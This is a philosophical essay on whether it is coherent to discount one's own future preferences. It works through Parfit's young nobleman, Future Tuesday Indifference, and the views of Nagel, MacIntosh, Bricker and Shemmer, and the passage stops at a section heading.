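# Discounting One's Own Future Preferences: Whether It Is Coherent, and How to Model Agents Who Do It

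## What it means to discount a future preference

People can often tell that they will want different things later in life. A future preference, in this sense, is one that a person does not yet have but expects to have, and she discounts it when she gives it little or no weight in deciding what to do now. Philosophers disagree about whether this is incoherent, merely imprudent, or not a mistake at all. Economists and psychologists encounter such discounting when they study saving, habits and careers, and they have to settle what exactly a person is discounting before they can model her.

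### A saver of thirty

A woman of thirty is deciding how much of her salary to put into a pension. She loves the mountains and thinks any money beyond a modest income should go to protecting wild land. She expects that at seventy she will have lost interest in wild land and will want a flat in town near her relatives. She decides to save very little, and quite different attitudes could explain that decision.

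A person may care less about how well her life goes at seventy than about how well it goes now. She grants that a comfortable winter at seventy would do her as much good then as one would now, but she gives it half the weight. This is a discount on later welfare, and she could apply it even if she expected to want the same things all her life.

Or she may discount the later preference itself, giving no weight to what she will want at seventy while still caring fully about her welfare then. She saves enough to keep herself warm, fed and in good company at that age, and gives the rest to a land trust, knowing that at seventy she would rather have the flat.

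A saver who seems to discount her future preferences may instead have predicted them wrongly. Suppose she assumes that at seventy she will still want to live in the mountains, so she buys a cabin at the end of a steep track instead of paying into a pension. She gives full weight to the preferences she expects to have, but she is wrong about what they will be. Better information would change her plan, but it wouldn't change the plan of a saver who discounts her later welfare or wishes, because that saver already has the information.

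How far a person's welfare can differ from the satisfaction of her preferences depends on what welfare is. *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality* (Brink 2010) sets out the usual accounts, on which a person's good may consist in pleasure, in the satisfaction of her desires, or in objective goods such as knowledge, achievement and friendship. She can ignore what she will want at seventy and still care fully about her welfare at that age if welfare consists in pleasure or objective goods, but she can hardly do so if it consists in getting what she wants at the time.

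### Ordinary reasons for wanting money sooner

Most people would rather have $1,000 at thirty than $1,000 at seventy, but we can't infer their attitude to time from this preference alone. At 3 per cent interest above inflation, $1,000 grows to about $3,260 in forty years, so the earlier payment is worth more. People may also be richer at seventy, when an extra $1,000 would benefit them less. They may also die before then. If someone has an 80 per cent chance of reaching seventy, the expected value of a benefit at that age is 80 per cent of what it would be if she were certain to live that long.

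Pure time preference is whatever remains once these reasons are out of the way. Lowry and Peterson (2011), in *Pure Time Preference*, define it as wanting something to come at one time rather than another merely because of when it comes. The form of it that matters here is caring less about a benefit only because it comes later, with its size and certainty held fixed. A simple formula keeps the pieces apart. Let the value that the saver now puts on a plan be

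V = Σ D(t) · p(t) · b(t)

where b(t) is the good that the plan would do her at a time t years away, p(t) is the chance that she will be there to get it, and D(t) is the weight she gives to a benefit purely for its distance. D is her discount function. Interest and the shrinking value of extra money affect b, and the risk of death affects p. Only a D that falls as t grows expresses pure time preference.

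Brink stresses that a person with no pure time preference may still treat the parts of her life very differently. If she will get more happiness out of the same resources in the prime of life, equal concern for every year gives her reason to spend more of them then. He also considers coherent, but does not defend, the view that a life that improves over time is better than one with the same goods in reverse order. Someone who held that view would save good things for later without caring about lateness itself.

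The same caution applies to preferences. If the saver halves the weight of her future wish for the flat because she thinks there is an even chance she will ever have that wish, she is discounting it because it is uncertain, not because it is in the future.

### Wanting now, and wanting then

A person can have preferences now about a later time, and she will also have preferences about that time when it comes. P(30, 70) is what the saver wants at thirty for her life at seventy, which includes the cabin. P(70, 70) is what she will want at seventy for those same years, which includes the flat. P(70, 30) is her wishes at seventy about what she did at thirty, including any regrets.

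Someone who gives no weight to P(70, 70) need not be short-sighted. She may have firm and detailed plans for her old age and make real sacrifices for them, but they are the plans of a woman of thirty. This is why the formula for V cannot describe her. Its discount function attaches to benefits according to when they arrive, and her discount attaches to rankings according to when she holds them. A model of her needs a different set of weights, for example

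V = Σ w(s) · U(s)

where U(s) is how good the whole plan looks by the preferences she has at age s, and w(s) is the weight that she now gives to those preferences. The saver who endows the land trust has w(30) = 1 and w(70) = 0, whatever her D may be. The formula hides a difficulty, since it takes for granted that one can measure the strength of a preference at thirty and of another at seventy on a common scale. Philosophers and economists often speak here of a self at a time, or time slice, meaning the person as she is at one moment with the preferences she has then.

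### Coherence and reasonableness

A person's attitudes are coherent if they fit together. Whether the things she cares about are worth caring about is a separate question of substantive reasonableness. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives an example of each kind of fault. Someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X has an irrational set of preferences, although each may be unobjectionable on its own. Someone who simply wants to suffer great pain at some future time, knowing that he will neither enjoy it nor gain by it, may have perfectly coherent preferences, but most people would still call his desire irrational. Making one's attitudes more coherent does not always help. Chappell remarks in *Parfit's Ethics* that a person whose concerns are wrong-headed enough may only become more consistently irrational.

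The saver's attitudes at a single moment seem consistent. She wants the land trust to have the money, and she believes that at seventy she will want the flat. She can hold that preference and that belief about a future preference without contradiction, just as she can love mountains and believe that her brother likes the beach. To show that she is incoherent, a critic needs a further principle linking what she wants now to what she expects to want.

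Some critics look for the fault in her conduct over time instead. An agent is exploitable if she would accept a series of offers that leaves her worse off at some time and never better off. Circular preferences make an agent exploitable. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, and starts with Z. She pays a penny to exchange Z for Y, another to exchange Y for X, and a third to exchange X for Z. She then has Z again, but three fewer pennies.

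Time consistency means keeping the same trade-off between two fixed future dates as they come nearer. In *Rationality and Time*, Parfit illustrates its failure with a man who in March prefers a greater reward in June to a lesser one in May, but by the end of April prefers the one in May. Suppose, for illustration, that the June reward is worth 10 and the May reward 6, and that he counts an immediate reward in full, a reward one month away at a half, two months away at a third, and three months away at a quarter. In March, the June reward is worth 2.5 to him and the May reward 2. When May arrives, the May reward is worth 6 and the June reward 5, so his preference has reversed. If he had instead halved the value of a reward for each month of delay, he would have preferred the May reward both times, by 1.5 to 1.25 in March and by 6 to 5 in May. Pure time preference, even when steep, therefore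 does not by itself make someone time-inconsistent.

The man who reverses himself is exploitable if he does not foresee the change. A trader can charge him in March to exchange a claim on the May reward for a claim on the June one, and charge him again in May to reverse the exchange. The saver can lose money in a similar way even with no time preference. At thirty she pays to exchange a claim on a town flat for one on a mountain cabin, each for use from the age of seventy, and at seventy she pays to exchange it back. She has the flat she started with and has paid two fees, which is a bad result by her standards at either age. She could have avoided this by foreseeing the second trade and declining the first.

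It is less clear that the loss shows the saver to be irrational. A trader could exploit a mother who leaves her claim to a daughter with different preferences in the same way, and nobody would call either woman incoherent. The saver's critic has to explain why conflicting preferences are irrational when they belong to one person at two ages but not when they belong to two people.

### Links between a younger and an older self

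Part of that explanation may lie in what connects a person at the two ages. Parfit (1973) distinguished two relations. The first, psychological connectedness, consists of direct links between a self at one time and a self at another. These links hold between an experience and the later memory of it, an intention and the act that carries it out, or different expressions of a lasting character trait. Shared beliefs also count. Connectedness comes in degrees because these links can vary in number and strength.

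Psychological continuity is an overlapping chain of such links. At seventy the saver may remember nothing of a particular day when she was thirty, but she can still be continuous with it through a chain of memories across the days between. If every link has to be strong, continuity either holds or does not. That is the more useful way to use the word, although Brink also lets continuity come in degrees. If the saver is closely connected at fifty to her life at thirty, and at seventy to her life at fifty, then at seventy she is continuous with her life at thirty, even if few direct links join the two.

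Connectedness is more than resemblance. Brink points out that a person who changes career after rethinking her priorities remains connected to her earlier self through the rethinking. Someone whose values changed because another person manipulated her would lack that connection. This matters for choice because some philosophers hold that one may care less about a later self as the connections weaken.

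### Three positions, and Sidgwick's question

According to the self-interest theory, it is rational for each person to do whatever would be best for her over her whole life. Parfit, who rejects the theory, adds that on any plausible account of a person's interests, she should discount for uncertainty but never for mere remoteness in time.

According to the present-aim theory, it is rational for her to do what best fulfils the aims she has now. Parfit distinguishes versions that take her present desires as they stand, versions that correct them for ignorance and confused thinking, and a critical version on which some desires are irrational and others may be rationally required. If her present desires are taken as they stand, a wish she will not have until she is seventy matters only as much as she cares about it at thirty.

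Thomas Nagel defended the view that reasons are timeless in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). On this view, a reason that a person will have at seventy already bears on what she should do at thirty. Brink reports that Nagel doubted the view applies when a person finds her own future values pernicious.

The self-interest theory includes temporal neutrality, the view that the timing of a benefit or harm within a life does not in itself affect how much it should count. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick wrote in *Methods of Ethics* that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now." He allowed for the greater certainty of the present and for changes in one's capacity for happiness, but otherwise found it as self-evident as an axiom of arithmetic that one ought not to prefer a lesser present good to a greater future one.

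John Rawls agreed with Sidgwick on this, though he disagreed with him about much else. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) calls pure time preference irrational in an individual because someone who has it does not view all moments as equally parts of one life. When a whole society discounts the future, he objects that this is unjust, because the living use their position in time to favour themselves over other people.

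Sidgwick also took neutrality to be common sense, probably wrongly. Scheffler (2021), in *Temporal Neutrality and the Bias Toward the Future*, observes that most people have robust preferences that conflict with it. This does not settle whether those preferences are mistaken. Lowry and Peterson argue that they need not always be, because timing may be a neutral ground for a preference even if it is not a rational one.

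Sidgwick himself saw a weakness in the principle. If an egoist may ask the utilitarian why he should sacrifice his own happiness for the greater happiness of someone else, Sidgwick replied, one may equally ask the egoist why he should sacrifice a present pleasure for a greater one in the future. If, as David Hume held, the self is only a series of feelings, why should one part of the series be concerned with another part any more than with some other series? Sidgwick declined to press the point on the ground that common sense does not think people need reasons for pursuing their own interest, which may be a fair excuse for moving on but hardly answers the question.

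Brink offers an argument based on compensation. Someone who saves at thirty is compensated when she benefits at seventy, because she is the same person, whereas someone who makes a sacrifice for a stranger may get nothing back. A sceptic will object that her thirty-year-old self gets nothing back either. Brink replies that a self at a single moment does not last long enough to make a sacrifice or be compensated for it. He also thinks the sceptic cannot appeal to a longer stretch of her life, since each moment belongs to indefinitely many overlapping stretches and nothing singles out one of them as the party to compensate.

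This reply seems harder for me-now sceptics to meet than for present-aim theorists, who can accept that a single person lives the whole life and still ask why preferences she does not yet have should guide her today. Neutrality alone does not answer that question. Sidgwick thought his principle would fit any account of a person's good that can be treated as a whole made up of parts at different times. A saver who expects to change her mind about what is good must decide which of her views to use before she can add up the parts. Brink would have her give her present and later ideals equal weight if both are reasonable, and give a worthless ideal no weight, whatever her age when she holds it.

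## The young nobleman who binds his older self

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise that she will refuse, even if he changes his mind and begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard the husband who pleads with her as a corrupted later self.

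In the notation used for the saver, the nobleman's w is 1 for his present preferences and 0 for the ones he expects in middle age. We can also suppose that he will keep a house and a modest income, so that he neglects his later preferences without neglecting his later welfare. He is a sophisticated agent, meaning one who foresees that his later selves will choose differently and plans around them. Economists call a document like his a commitment device. It protects him from the loss the saver took on her two exchanges, because it stops him from making the second one.

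### What his wife owes him

Parfit tells the story to raise a question about promises. In middle age the husband asks his wife to revoke the document and says that he releases her from her promise. Most people think that anyone of sound mind can waive a promise made to him, whatever the promise was. Parfit compares the husband to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat. A smoker who has asked a friend to withhold cigarettes and then begs for one is different, because craving clouds his judgement. But Parfit supposes that the wife sees nothing wrong with her husband's judgement.

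She can still believe the promise holds if she thinks she made it to someone else. She loved a young man with ideals, and the cynical landowner in front of her is at most his later self. The young man is no longer there to release her, just as a dead friend cannot release us from a promise to look after his children. Parfit considers the objection that people could escape debts and punishments by announcing that an earlier self incurred them. He replies that such announcements can be insincere, and others can recognise this, whereas the wife did not choose her belief about her husband.

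Even if she is right to refuse, he may have been wrong to ask. Talk of successive selves may weaken his position. Parfit notes that if I promise that I and all my later selves will help you, you may object that I can commit only my present self. The same objection applies to the nobleman. If the man of fifty is so unlike him that they are almost two people, it is unclear what entitles the younger man to give away an estate that the older one would otherwise own.

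### Nagel's argument

Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* contains the best-known argument that a person in the nobleman's position makes a mistake about reasons. MacIntosh's *Prudence and the Reasons of Rational Persons* (2001) reconstructs the argument in order to reject it. Nagel argues against the view, usually credited to Hume, that a person's reasons for acting come from the desires he has at the time. He objects that, on this view, a person could have reason to prepare for something he knows he will have reason not to do, no reason to prepare for something he knows he will want to do, and reason today to bring about what he will have reason to undo tomorrow. To avoid these results, which he considers absurd, Nagel offers a different account of reasons.

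1. At fifty he will have a reason to keep some of the land, perhaps because it would let him provide for his family.
2. Reasons do not come into force only when someone feels their pull. If there will be a reason to bring something about, there is already a reason to promote it.
3. So he has that reason now, and he should weigh it against his reasons for giving all the land away.
4. If he refuses, he is claiming that a consideration which will justify him at fifty counts for nothing today, merely because today is not then. Only someone who takes the present to be more real than other times, and fails to see it as one time among others, could believe this.

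The conclusion gives the nobleman only a reason to keep some land, and the peasants' need may easily outweigh it. He can also challenge the first step. According to Nagel, a desire bears on what we should do only by affecting what would be good, so a wish for more land need not be a reason even at fifty. Brink reported that Nagel hesitated over people who find their own future values pernicious, and the nobleman is one of them, since he calls his later self corrupted. The argument has more force against the saver, who sees nothing wrong with wanting a flat near her relatives.

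Timeless reasons would also apply to the older man. If the peasants' poverty is a good reason to give up the land, it will still be one when he no longer cares about it, and he would then be wrong to ask his wife to revoke the document. Nagel's argument therefore gives no special authority to a person's later desires.

### Reasons that hold only for a time

A present-aim theorist denies the second step. Parfit argues that someone can have a reason at one time and lack it at another because their aims or the world have changed. He says it was not irrational in the nineteenth century to devote oneself to making Esperanto the international language, but it may be irrational now that English has become that language. Such a reason disappears only if the aim behind it does. Parfit quotes Bernard Williams for the general outlook: "The correct perspective on one's life is from now."

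Someone who takes this view can also believe that the future is real. The nobleman can be certain that he will one day be fifty and still deny that this alone obliges him to adopt the wishes he will have then, just as his brother's existence does not oblige him to adopt his brother's wishes.

The reply does not commit the nobleman to neglecting his old age. If the present-aim theory took desires as they stand, any act could be rational for someone who wanted it enough. Parfit prefers the critical version, and he points out that it could require people to care equally about all the parts of their lives, so long as this concern need not override every other. The nobleman could meet that requirement by caring as much about being warm and well fed at seventy as about being so today, while caring more about the peasants than about either. Temporal neutrality about welfare therefore does not distinguish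 the present-aim theory from the self-interest theory.

### Parfit's dilemma for the self-interest theory

The self-interest theorist thinks the nobleman should ignore the peasants' wishes, except where they affect him, but should not ignore his own wishes at fifty. Parfit asks what could justify treating the two differently. He calls the self-interest theory a hybrid because it allows a person to give special importance to himself but not to the present. An impartial moralist gives special importance to neither, and a present-aim theorist allows a person to give it to both.

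Parfit presents the problem as a dispute among defenders of impartiality, self-interest and present aims. Hastings Rashdall, arguing for impartiality, had asked how anyone who knows of the whole could reasonably take the point of view of a part. The self-interest theorist answers that he is not the whole, and sees no reason why his point of view should not be his own. The present-aim theorist can then give a similar answer. The nobleman is deciding what to do now, so why shouldn't his point of view be his present one?

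Parfit sharpens this with pairs of claims that differ only in the word "now". One such pair is:

- I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine.
- I can rationally now ignore desires that are not mine now.

The self-interest theorist needs the first claim, since without it he would have to serve everyone's desires, but he also has to reject the second. Parfit thinks that anyone who accepts the first claim should accept the second, because "I" and "now" both pick out the standpoint from which someone decides. If reasons can hold for one person and not for another, they can also hold for the same person at one time and not at another. If they cannot vary even between persons, nobody has a special reason to look after himself, and we should accept impartial morality instead of the self-interest theory. Nagel's own argument leads toward impartial morality, since a person who must see the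 present as one time among others can hardly avoid seeing himself as one person among others. Nagel did conclude that timeless reasons might have to be reasons for everybody, though Parfit reports that Nagel later accepted that some reasons are relative to persons.

Parfit argues that the same reasoning leaves ordinary loyalties intact, such as the special weight a mother gives her children at all times. Her children cannot be hers today and not tomorrow, so adding "now" to "her children" would change nothing. When a relation can end, the duty does depend on the time. A doctor has special obligations to her current patients, but not to former patients who have moved to another doctor.

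### Replies on behalf of self-interest

A self-interest theorist could say that concern for oneself is uniquely rational, and so needs no support from a general principle about persons and times. Parfit denies that it is more rational than the desire to create beauty or gain knowledge, or devotion to a good cause. The nobleman's case seems to support Parfit, since it is hard to believe that he would be more rational if he cared more about his own estate than about the people who work on it.

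Others object, much as Brink did to the sceptic about compensation, that only persons have interests and momentary selves have none. This objection works against someone who thinks each person should pursue the good of himself-at-this-moment. If that good is pleasure, such a person should accept fifty years of agony to feel slightly better now, which Parfit calls absurd. Parfit is also willing to grant that "me-now" has no interests. But the objection doesn't work against the nobleman, who can agree that he is one person who will live for decades and still want the peasants to have the land.

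The self-interest theorist does better to explain why persons and times deserve different treatment. Parfit admits that they are alike only formally, in how the words "I" and "now" work. Sidgwick held that the distinction between one individual and another is "real and fundamental", and nobody would say the same of the distinction between two days of one man's life. If only the first distinction is fundamental, the hybrid is no longer arbitrary. Parfit's answer depends on his view of personal identity, which holds that the unity of a life is a less deep fact than Sidgwick supposed, so the formal analogy does not win the argument alone. Even if Sidgwick was right, equal concern for how the nobleman will fare at each age does not settle how much his later opinions should count, just as it did not for the saver.

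David Sobel has tried to close that gap while agreeing with Hume that reasons come from what people care about. Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, sets out Sobel's transfer principle, on which anyone who will later have a reason to get something has a reason now to make it easier to get. Sobel defends the principle partly by arguing that people persist through time, and that if the same person has both present and future concerns, it is not arbitrary for his reasons to depend on all of them.

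Shemmer replies that this assumes what Sobel needs to prove. I will have a birthday in ten years, but that does not mean I should celebrate it today. Similarly, the fact that a concern will be mine does not settle when I should act on it. Appealing to the whole person also seems to bring in past concerns, such as a childhood wish to become a fireman. Sobel hopes to exclude these by counting only desires about the moment at which one has them, but Shemmer objects that most of what we want for its own sake lies in the future, even something as near as dancing this evening. Shemmer imagines that he will one day lose his intellectual interests and live to accumulate wealth. He does not think such a life wrong, but it does not attract him now, and he doubts that he must work today towards its success. According to Shemmer, Sobel recognises this difficulty but does not answer it. The nobleman is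 in much the same position, except that he does think his later aims wrong.

Some philosophers who disagree with Parfit on other points accept his rejection of the self-interest theory. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be Impersonal*, agrees that the theory is wrong and says that he has no interest in defending it. If they are right, a critic who thinks the nobleman should count his later wishes has to argue for this without assuming that everyone should always do what is best for himself.

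### MacIntosh: loyalty to one set of values at a time

MacIntosh thinks Hume's view can be defended on its own terms, starting from what it is to have a preference. Someone who prefers an outcome has reason to do whatever makes it more likely. Usually this includes keeping the preference, because people who stop wanting a thing stop working for it. They are free to drop the preference once nothing they do could make a difference. MacIntosh imagines a collector of peaches who may take up philosophy after peaches become extinct. Occasionally, a person also has reason to drop a preference because doing so is the best way to satisfy it. For example, a prisoner who cares only about a shorter sentence may find that others will help him only if he comes to care about keeping agreements for its own sake.

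When values change in these ways, a person has no reason by his old values to resist the new ones. The nobleman's change would be different. If he stops caring about the peasants he will stop helping them, so by his present lights he should try to prevent it. MacIntosh discusses a similar case, in which growing older will inevitably replace one value with another that conflicts with it. He concludes that the person should act on the earlier value while he holds it and on the later one once he has it, and that reason never requires him to serve both. The young man is then right to sign the document, and the landowner is right to plead with his wife. (In a footnote MacIntosh leaves open whether someone who has lost a value that he had reason to keep should go on acting on it.)

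Foreseen preferences still matter on this view, but only through present ones. A person may want his future wishes to come true. He may need to satisfy a future wish to do what he wants now, as when a writer with no appetite buys food because hunger would interrupt tomorrow's work. Or he may have to plan around a future wish as he would around the weather. In MacIntosh's example, a woman most wants a career that demands total commitment, but she expects to develop a strong desire for children, which would probably ruin it. She trains for a less demanding career because the likely alternative is a string of temporary jobs. The nobleman likewise treats his later greed as a risk he can guard against.

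This makes him consistent at every moment, but Nagel objected to the sequence as a whole. Suppose the young man spends a tenth of the estate on lawyers to make the document secure, and the older landowner he becomes spends another tenth trying to break it. Each acts sensibly by his own preferences, but at both ages he would rather have had the same division of the land without the legal fees. MacIntosh accepts that people can end up in such conflicts but denies that the conflicts show any failure of reason.

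MacIntosh also argues against Nagel with an example from Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear deterrence. A leader wants to minimize harm. An enemy will probably destroy her country unless she sincerely wants to retaliate, and the enemy can detect a bluff. Retaliation would be useless, because everyone at home would already be dead. If harm is timelessly bad, she ought not to want to retaliate, yet wanting to is her best chance of preventing harm. MacIntosh infers that a theory of timeless reasons gives contradictory verdicts about what she should make herself want, and that her reasons must change with her situation.

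Most philosophers, as MacIntosh concedes, would say instead that she has good reason to acquire an irrational desire. MacIntosh thinks Nagel cannot say this, because Nagel holds that every act involves a desire to do it, so a duty to act well entails a duty to have the right desires. But whether wanting something would benefit someone and whether the thing is worth wanting seem to be separate questions, just as a bribe for believing something is not evidence that it is true. Besides, nobody is rewarding the nobleman for losing his ideals. MacIntosh's account of how values may change helps the nobleman more than the attack on timeless reasons does.

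### Bricker: averaging over a life

Where MacIntosh would have a person act on one set of preferences at a time, Bricker (1980), in *Prudence*, combines them all. He describes a man who achieves every goal he set himself in youth and then in old age looks back on them with disgust. By the young man's standards the life was prudent, and by the old man's it was a waste. Bricker thinks neither verdict acceptable by itself. The prudent life is the one that best satisfies the person's preferences taken from a timeless standpoint, and Bricker constructs that standpoint by averaging:

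U(x) = (1/T) · Σ u(t, x)

Here x is a possible life, T is its length, and u(t, x) is how good that whole life is according to the preferences the person would have at time t if he lived it. The most prudent life is the one with the highest U. Like the saver's formula, this one needs a common scale for preferences at different ages, but Bricker's scale must also cover different possible lives. He calls the resulting precision somewhat bogus.

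He averages the yearly ratings because adding them would favor a life just for being longer. A man of fifty with incurable cancer can die now or live one more year in steep decline. Throughout his life he has rated the shorter life at 101 and the longer at 100. Adding the ratings for each year gives the longer life 5,100 and the shorter 5,050, even though he never prefers the longer one. Averaging gives the longer life 100 and the shorter 101, which matches his preference.

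Bricker also judges each life by the preferences of the person who would live it. Otherwise someone could become perfectly prudent by taking a pill that made him a miserable slave and also made him prefer whatever actually happens to anything that might have happened. By his own preferences, no other life would be better.

Suppose the nobleman has fifty adult years and holds his ideals for the first fifteen. If he gives the land away, he rates his life at 10 while he has his ideals and at 2 afterwards. If he keeps it, he rates his life at 0 and then at 6. Giving the land away averages 4.4 over the fifty years and keeping it averages 4.2, so the gift is slightly more prudent. If his ideals would last only ten years, the averages become 3.6 and 4.8, and he should keep the land. On this account, he is wrong to give his later preferences no weight, even if the gift is the prudent choice.

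He would do better than either if he gave the land away and managed to keep his ideals for life, for an average of 10. Bricker welcomes this sort of result, since he thinks a prudent person adjusts his preferences to suit his life as well as the reverse. But the same reasoning would favour abandoning the ideals tomorrow and enjoying the estate (6) over giving it away and regretting it (4.4). The nobleman would be appalled by that advice, and Bricker's formula counts his horror only for as long as he would feel it.

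Bricker discusses two cases of this kind. In the first, a would-be philosopher can take a post in rural Wyoming, which he dreads but would come to love, or drive a taxi in New York and stay mildly dissatisfied. Bricker thinks Wyoming is the prudent choice. He is less comfortable with the second case, a complacency pill that would make someone content with anything that happened to him. He suggests that a sharp enough break in a person's preferences amounts to death, so the contented person would be somebody else. The nobleman makes this claim about losing his ideals. If we believe him, the landowner's preferences drop out of the average, which then clearly favors the gift. They stay in if we think he is only describing what happens to many people by fifty. Bricker suspects that personal identity comes in degrees, and he leaves the question of how the average should reflect this to a fuller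 theory.

He also takes no position on whether it is rational to be prudent in his sense. The nobleman can therefore use the account to work out how much prudence he is giving up for the peasants, but not to decide whether he should mind giving it up.

### Shemmer: protecting what one really cares about

Shemmer agrees with MacIntosh that reasons come only from what a person cares about now, but he thinks this fails to explain why people often feel they should look after their future health even when they would much rather not. If only present desires matter, it is hard to see why someone should resist a strong one. People also differ widely in how much weight they give the future, and we don't usually call them irrational for it. Sobel's principle, which gives everyone a reason to serve every future concern, cannot easily account for these differences.

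Part of the explanation is that people misjudge what they care about, because temptation, anger, fear and social pressure make a passing urge seem like a settled concern. More time to think may not help, because they start with the wrong idea of what they value. Shemmer's example is Ilya, who is twenty and about to spend two weeks driving with friends. He cares about not being injured, but he knows he will persuade himself that he doesn't when his friends egg him on. So before the trip he adopts a policy of treating his future reasons as important now and giving less weight to any desire that conflicts with them, including a desire to give up the policy.

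Shemmer compares this to a constitution. If repealing a law takes two-thirds of the votes instead of half, each vote for repeal counts for three-quarters of what it otherwise would. Likewise, Ilya can still abandon his policy, but only if he has much stronger reasons than usual. This is justified because he is more likely to do what he really wants by following the policy than by trusting his judgement in the car.

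The nobleman's arrangement is much like a constitution, with his wife's consent in place of the two-thirds vote, but he uses it to protect his present aims against his future ones. Shemmer's reasoning would support him if wealth and comfort were going to distort his judgement. It would support the opposite policy if he were carried away now, perhaps by friends at university who talk constantly about revolution, and cared more about his family's future than he can admit. We cannot tell which is the case without knowing more about him.

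If the nobleman sees clearly and really does not care what he will want at fifty, Shemmer has no objection to him. The same is true of the reckless mountaineer in Shemmer's opening example, who refuses to use a rope and insists that he couldn't care less about ending up in a wheelchair. Most people will still want to criticise the mountaineer.

### A wrong done to a later self

Parfit wanted to be able to criticise such people too. He imagines a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that it may make him suffer greatly fifty years later. Parfit argues that the boy need not be irrational, because the links between him and the old man are weak, but proposes that great imprudence is morally wrong. He thinks it is not enough to call the boy imprudent, because once people stop believing that imprudence is irrational, the word merely describes him, as "unchaste" does for those who see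 nothing wrong in unchastity. Bernard Williams, reviewing Parfit's book, observed that feckless readers who had hoped for liberation would be disappointed.

Parfit sees two ways to fit this into morality. One is a general duty to make things go better, impartially considered. The boy adds to the suffering in the world, and the fact that the suffering will be his own does not excuse him. The other is a special obligation to one's own future self, like the obligations people have to their children, pupils or patients. Traditional morality already recognised some duties to oneself, such as developing one's talents, but it had no general rule against imprudence. Parfit thinks this was partly because people believed it was enough to criticise imprudence as irrational.

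Parfit's comparison with future generations suggests an answer to the objection that people may do as they like with their own lives. If the boy owes a duty only to himself, it seems that he can release himself from it. But the old man does not exist yet, has no vote, and cannot defend himself, so the boy cannot waive the duty on his behalf. A drawback of the comparison is that it strengthens the case for stopping people from harming themselves, since we already think it right to stop them from harming others.

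Philosophers had argued over the proposal before the book appeared. In *Summary of discussion*, Dennett (1982) suggested that imprudence is immoral to the extent that it later burdens society. By that standard, a smoker who pays for his own care and has no dependants does little wrong. Parfit held that adding to total suffering deserves criticism even if it burdens nobody else. Richard Rorty questioned whether a fault must be either irrational or immoral. Harry Frankfurt and Alasdair MacIntyre looked for alternatives in a person's relation to himself and in special duties like those of a parent. Catherine Wilson has since argued, more cautiously, that prudence sometimes has a moral side because it concerns how a present self treats a future one.

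The comparison with parents helps separate the boy from the nobleman. A father who exposed his son to a serious risk of lung cancer for the sake of a small pleasure would gravely wrong him. A father who gave the family estate to its tenants, and left his son a house and a decent income, would disappoint a son who wanted the land, but many people would think he was entitled to do it, and some would admire him. We owe other people some care for how their lives go, but we much less often owe them the fulfilment of their wishes about property. If duties to later selves are similar, the boy violates them by disregarding his later welfare, but the nobleman does not, because he disregards only his later preferences.

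## The man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays

The nobleman disregards what he will want in middle age, but not how comfortable he will be. Parfit also describes a man who disregards how he will feel on future Tuesdays. This man is a hedonist who cares greatly, and equally, about the quality of his experiences on every other future day. He minds pain in the normal way during a Tuesday, but he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this Future Tuesday Indifference.

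The man knows that an operation on Tuesday would hurt far more than one on Wednesday, that he himself will feel the pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar, so he is not making any ordinary mistake. Nor is he choosing the worse pain as a penance or to toughen himself. He prefers the agony only because it will be on a Tuesday, and Parfit says that "this is no reason."

This man gives no weight to his welfare on future Tuesdays. He also knows that when Tuesday comes he will badly want the pain to stop, and he gives no weight to that preference either. He combines two kinds of discounting that were separate in the saver's case.

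### An argument against desire-based theories

Many philosophers and economists think all our reasons for acting come from our desires. In *Rationality and Reasons*, Parfit calls such theories desire-based. They include every version of the present-aim theory except the critical one. He holds a value-based theory instead, on which reasons come from facts about what is worth achieving.

In *Reasons and Persons* he uses the Tuesday case against Hume's followers, who think that a desire can be irrational only if it involves some mistake in belief or reasoning. In steps, the argument is:

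1. The man knows the facts and is thinking clearly, and he would rather have agony on Tuesday than mild pain on Wednesday.
2. If all reasons came from desires, he would have most reason to choose the agony.
3. In fact he has no reason to choose it and a strong reason not to.
4. So some reasons do not come from desires, and there can be reasons for or against having a desire.

A desire-based theorist might answer that nobody who thought clearly would have this man's preference. Parfit considers the same reply about someone who would rather destroy the world than have his finger scratched. If the theorist defines clear thinking to exclude anyone with such a preference, he must first decide which preferences are irrational, which his theory was supposed to make unnecessary. If he is predicting what people would want after careful thought, he may be wrong. Parfit adds that even if the prediction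 is correct, a complete theory should be able to explain what would be wrong with the preference if someone did have it.

Parfit objects to a preference between two pains that depends only on when each one occurs, and not on how bad it is. He does not think anyone irrational for loving cold showers or hating the squeak of chalk, since these are likes and dislikes of sensations. He also approves of a whim that Nagel imagined, a desire that there should be parsley on the moon.

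He also allows that an irrational desire can indirectly give someone a reason. A claustrophobe who knows she is in no danger still has a reason to leave a small room, because she hates being in it. The Tuesday man may have a similar reason. If he would spend all of Monday dreading a mild pain on Wednesday, but would not dread agony on Tuesday, he could spare himself the dread by choosing the agony. The dread would have to be terrible to justify that choice.

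Parfit invented the man partly to cast doubt on the bias towards the near, his name for the pure time preference about pain that most people have to some degree. He places a second man between this bias and the indifference to Tuesdays. The second man cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about everything after that. He would choose three weeks of pain thirteen months from now over two weeks of pain eleven months from now, since he counts the three weeks as only one and a half. Parfit finds it hard to believe that a pain could matter half as much because it comes in 53 weeks instead of 52. He compares the second man to an altruist who gives generously to flood victims within a mile of his home, but nothing to those a quarter of a mile further away.

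The ordinary bias towards the near involves no such line, and Parfit allows in *Reasons and Persons* that it may be defensible. He was less tolerant in *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995). People sometimes put off an ordeal even though they know waiting will make it worse. He claimed that the extra pain is a reason not to wait, and that the delay itself is no reason to wait.

### Street's defence

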